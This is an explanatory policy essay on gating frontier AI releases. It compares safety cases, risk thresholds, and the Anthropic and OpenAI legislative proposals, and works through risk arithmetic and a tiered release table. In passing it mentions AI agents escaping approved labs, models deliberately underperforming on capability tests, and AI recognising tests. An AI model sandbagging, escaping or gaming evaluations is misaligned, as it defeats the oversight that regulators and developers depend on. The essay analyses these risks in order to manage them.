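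In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, proposed pairing each sign of danger with a required level of protection. If a model passed a certain hacking test, for example, its monitoring would have to catch a certain share of attacks. This is better than a capability threshold that only requires "adequate" safeguards, because outsiders can check both the danger sign and the level of protection.

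### What the proposals would require

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method for writing safety cases, requires engineers to justify every step from evidence to claim and search for "defeaters", which are reasons a step might be wrong. Suppose a developer claims that an agent can't reach the internet during testing, and a reviewer objects that it could send requests through another program on the same computer. The developer must disprove the objection, fix the weakness, or record it as a remaining doubt and explain why the doubt is acceptable.

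The aim is an argument so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. This aim partly addresses Greenblatt's worry that people who argue for safety stop looking for danger. A regulator could let developers leave more doubts unresolved when less is at stake.

Two leading developers published competing plans for federal law in June 2026. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish any disagreement with its main claims.

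Anthropic offers several options for the gate. Under one, an agency could ban further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use, but only after one of four violations. Three concern missing or inadequate reports and evaluations. The fourth is a finding by the developer or evaluator that the models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm". To prevent abuse, the law could forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

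This is weaker than FAA approval, because a developer could release a model without waiting for the agency to accept the evidence. It would also give evaluators much of the power, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate them and randomly assign the best ones to developers. The word "significant" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so two honest evaluators might disagree about the same model.

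OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. But federal agencies could not use a model whose developer had skipped evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

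The Institute for Security and Technology argued that an evaluator who can't withhold permission doesn't really control which models are released. It also noted that the deadline rule would allow models to be released when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggested a limited extension instead. A draft House bill implies a CAISI budget of roughly $100 million a year, and the Institute thinks hiring experts away from industry would strain that budget. But with only about five frontier developers to assess, government assessors might still be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

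In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing better AI without people), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but calls Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If companies could still be sued, a developer that had passed every test would at least have a reason to keep looking for faults.

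On 30 November, OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

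OpenAI has suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4.

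Perplexity is easy to measure and fairly objective, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they help criminals do. The score may also not reflect skills that a model gains from later training or new tools.

A duty to show safeguards before each step would be a real limit if someone enforced it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI post, is therefore too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

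| Proposal | Target | Main evidence | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds (Koessler and colleagues) | A stated probability for each harm | Risk estimates and tests of dangerous skills | Threshold informs the decision but does not settle it |
| Capability thresholds | A level of skill, with no failure rate | Tests of dangerous skills | Developer adds safeguards or waits |
| Assurance 2.0 | Depends on the system | Structured argument with recorded doubts | Left to the authority |
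| Anthropic's framework | No "significant risk" of catastrophe | Risk reports and outside review | Agency or court may act after a listed violation |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None; "severe risk" has no definition | CAISI evaluation before release | None, except for use by federal agencies |
| Amodei's five principles | Risks "very small" | Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Legal limits on self-improvement and pace |
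| Altman and Brockman's limits | A level of capability, with no number yet | Perplexity and proof of safeguards | Agreement among companies, with no named enforcer |

### One target divided among twenty releases

The following figures are illustrative, and no government has adopted them. Suppose the public will accept a one-in-a-million chance each year of an AI event that kills a million people. That is one expected death a year, which is 100 times looser than the British criterion for 50 deaths would be if someone extended it that far. If developers make 20 major releases a year and share the allowance equally, each release may add

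1/1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5 in 100 million

Suppose a developer presents a safety case that appears to meet this limit exactly. Reviewers see a 1% chance that the argument is unsound. If it is, they put the chance that the release causes the event at 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event, which is 200 times the limit. Twenty such releases would create a 1 in 5,000 chance of the event each year, or 200 expected deaths instead of one.

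Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why doubt about the argument matters so much by writing the full risk as a sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

In the example, the first part is just under 5 in 100 million and the second is 1 in 100,000. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would remove only the first part, because the proof might be wrong.

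If an argument that puts a risk at almost zero contains a mistake, the estimate is probably too low, because nearly any other value is higher. With a moderate risk, a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, a talk about the Large Hadron Collider in which Mangano mentioned probabilities of disaster below 1 in 10^40. Any human argument is far more likely than that to contain a flaw, so the figure is better evidence of the physicists' confidence than of the actual risk.

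A 1% estimate for the chance of a serious flaw in a frontier model's safety case may be too low, because safety cases rely on a much younger science than biomedical research or hospital dosing. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on it.

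Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A developer's theory might be that an AI's written reasoning reveals its plans. The model might be a list of the ways the AI could escape, and the calculations would use its test results. If each part has a 99.5% chance of being adequate, there is still about a 1.5% chance that at least one is inadequate.

A single argument would meet the allowance in the example only if reviewers believed that the chance of a flaw in it was no more than 1 in 20,000. Adding a second, fully independent argument would help more than refining the first. If each had a 1% chance of being unsound, both would fail in 1 in 10,000 cases, and the added risk would be twice the allowance. But if both relied on tests that the AI could recognise, and the second failed in half the cases where the first did, the added risk would be 100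 times the allowance.

Developers can also reduce the harm if the argument is wrong. A model with little capability in biology is unlikely to help start a pandemic, even if its developer has misjudged how it tends to behave. Evidence about what a model can do may therefore be more useful than evidence about what it tends to do, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming on the tests.

### When a model can't meet the target

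Russell would not release such a model. On this view, developers chose to build systems they don't understand, and the public should not lower its standard to suit them. Regulators treat reactors in much the same way. But in the example, this approach would keep every model with dangerous abilities off the market until someone found a far more reliable kind of argument, which might take decades. Supporters of the approach should say openly that it could amount to a ban. They would also need a rule for unreleased models, since the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation.

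A developer could instead limit access or capability, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos to approved organisations. In the example, the limits would have to cut the risk posed by an unsound argument from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200,000. That is conceivable where the danger comes from criminals, because vetting could exclude nearly all of them as long as nobody steals the model. Vetting does much less to control an agent's own behaviour, since an agent can escape from an approved laboratory too. Strong barriers would help more with that, and so would leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data, although researchers could then not use the model for those subjects.

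Some developers would release a model if it was no more dangerous than those already available. French railway engineers follow a similar rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one in service. The rule makes sense for trains because the public has accepted the risk of the existing ones, but nobody has accepted the risk of existing frontier models in the same way.

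The FDA clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip joint, reached American patients this way, and the company recalled it in 2010 after too many had failed early. Researchers later traced the chain of comparisons behind it through 95 devices over more than five decades. Such a chain can end in a device very different from any that has been shown to be safe.

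Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company includes its rivals' expected models in the comparison, all of them can behave recklessly because each expects the others to. They advise against measuring the increase as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The remaining answer is to accept more risk for the benefits, and the case for this is stronger than advocates of strict limits may expect. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to ten expected deaths, and a model that speeds up medical research might easily save more people than that. With 20 releases a year, the chance of such a disaster rises to 1 in 5,000, but each person's yearly chance of dying in one is still only 1 in 40 million, far below the one in a million that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable.

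Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, partly because figures for each person's risk leave out much of the damage. A million sudden deaths could overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments. The people at risk may also not be the ones who benefit, and most of them never agreed to take the risk.

The only benefit that counts is what people would lose by waiting for better evidence. Suppose three more months of work would cut the ten expected deaths to one, but 25 people would die because the delay slowed medical progress. The work would prevent only nine deaths, so releasing the model now would be better. But if the risk from an unsound argument were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same work would prevent 90 deaths and the developer should wait.

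### False precision

The right choice in that example depends on a number that reviewers can only guess. Critics can fairly ask what "5 in 100 million" means when experts' estimates of AI risk differ widely.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned against the launch, though they had no large statistical trials to support them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough probabilities from experts. This is partly right, because a company that releases a model without estimating the risk still accepts that risk, but a rough estimate can't settle a close case.

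The added risk in the example is far above the allowance. If the reviewers' 1% was ten times too high, the added risk would still be 20 times the allowance. If their 1 in 1,000 was also ten times too high, the added risk would be twice the allowance, which a sensible regulator would not treat as a clear failure. Regulators could reduce false precision by sorting risks into tenfold bands, as IEC 61508 does with failure rates.

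For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might run deeper tests or refer the decision to its board or a regulator. They also worry that developers will produce conveniently low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the pathogen's release, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure.

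### Who may set the number?

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest frequency that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. This 100,000-fold gap reflects different judgments about costs, benefits and fear, rather than differences in engineering. That is why Koessler and colleagues regard regulators, not companies, as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI.

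Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Even if Amodei's proposals are right, this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to choose the limits. OpenAI agrees in principle, and its blueprint leaves the rules to democratic governments.

A government could still lose control of the standard without noticing. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous. The institute wants the public body to publish its methods and have the final say over them. American agencies normally must invite public comment before changing binding rules, which would make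 it harder for companies to settle the details in private.

Nuclear regulators have shown how to ask the public such a question. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted on safety goals for reactors and compared nuclear power with coal. It decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. People can argue about that figure without understanding reactor physics. Setting a limit for AI is harder, because a pandemic started with AI's help would also kill people in countries that had no say in the limit.

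The table below applies to AI the rule that older industries share. The boundaries between its rows are judgments, and a legislature could draw them elsewhere. If assessors can't rule out a more serious harm, they should use the stricter row until they have evidence that a less strict one is enough.

| Worst plausible harm | Example | Evidence | Who checks it | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
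| Inconvenience or small losses | A poor summary of a restaurant review | Ordinary tests and users' complaints | Developer | Developer's own decision |
| Death or serious injury of a few people | A wrong drug dose | Hazard analysis for the stated use, a failure target, representative tests and a separate safeguard | Assessors outside the development team | Approval from the product's regulator, where the law requires it |
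| Dozens to thousands of deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | A cyberattack on many hospitals | A full safety case, with determined attempts to defeat the safeguards and escape the barriers | Outside evaluators whom the developer did not choose | No objection from an authority that can refuse |
| Tens of thousands of deaths or more | An engineered pandemic | Strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, or several independent arguments and safeguards | Government specialists and outside experts who try to refute the case | Acceptance by a public authority, then access in stages |
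| Permanent harm to humanity | Loss of control over far more capable systems | Arguments more reliable than any that developers can now supply | Reviewers from several countries | No release or internal use until governments accept the evidence |
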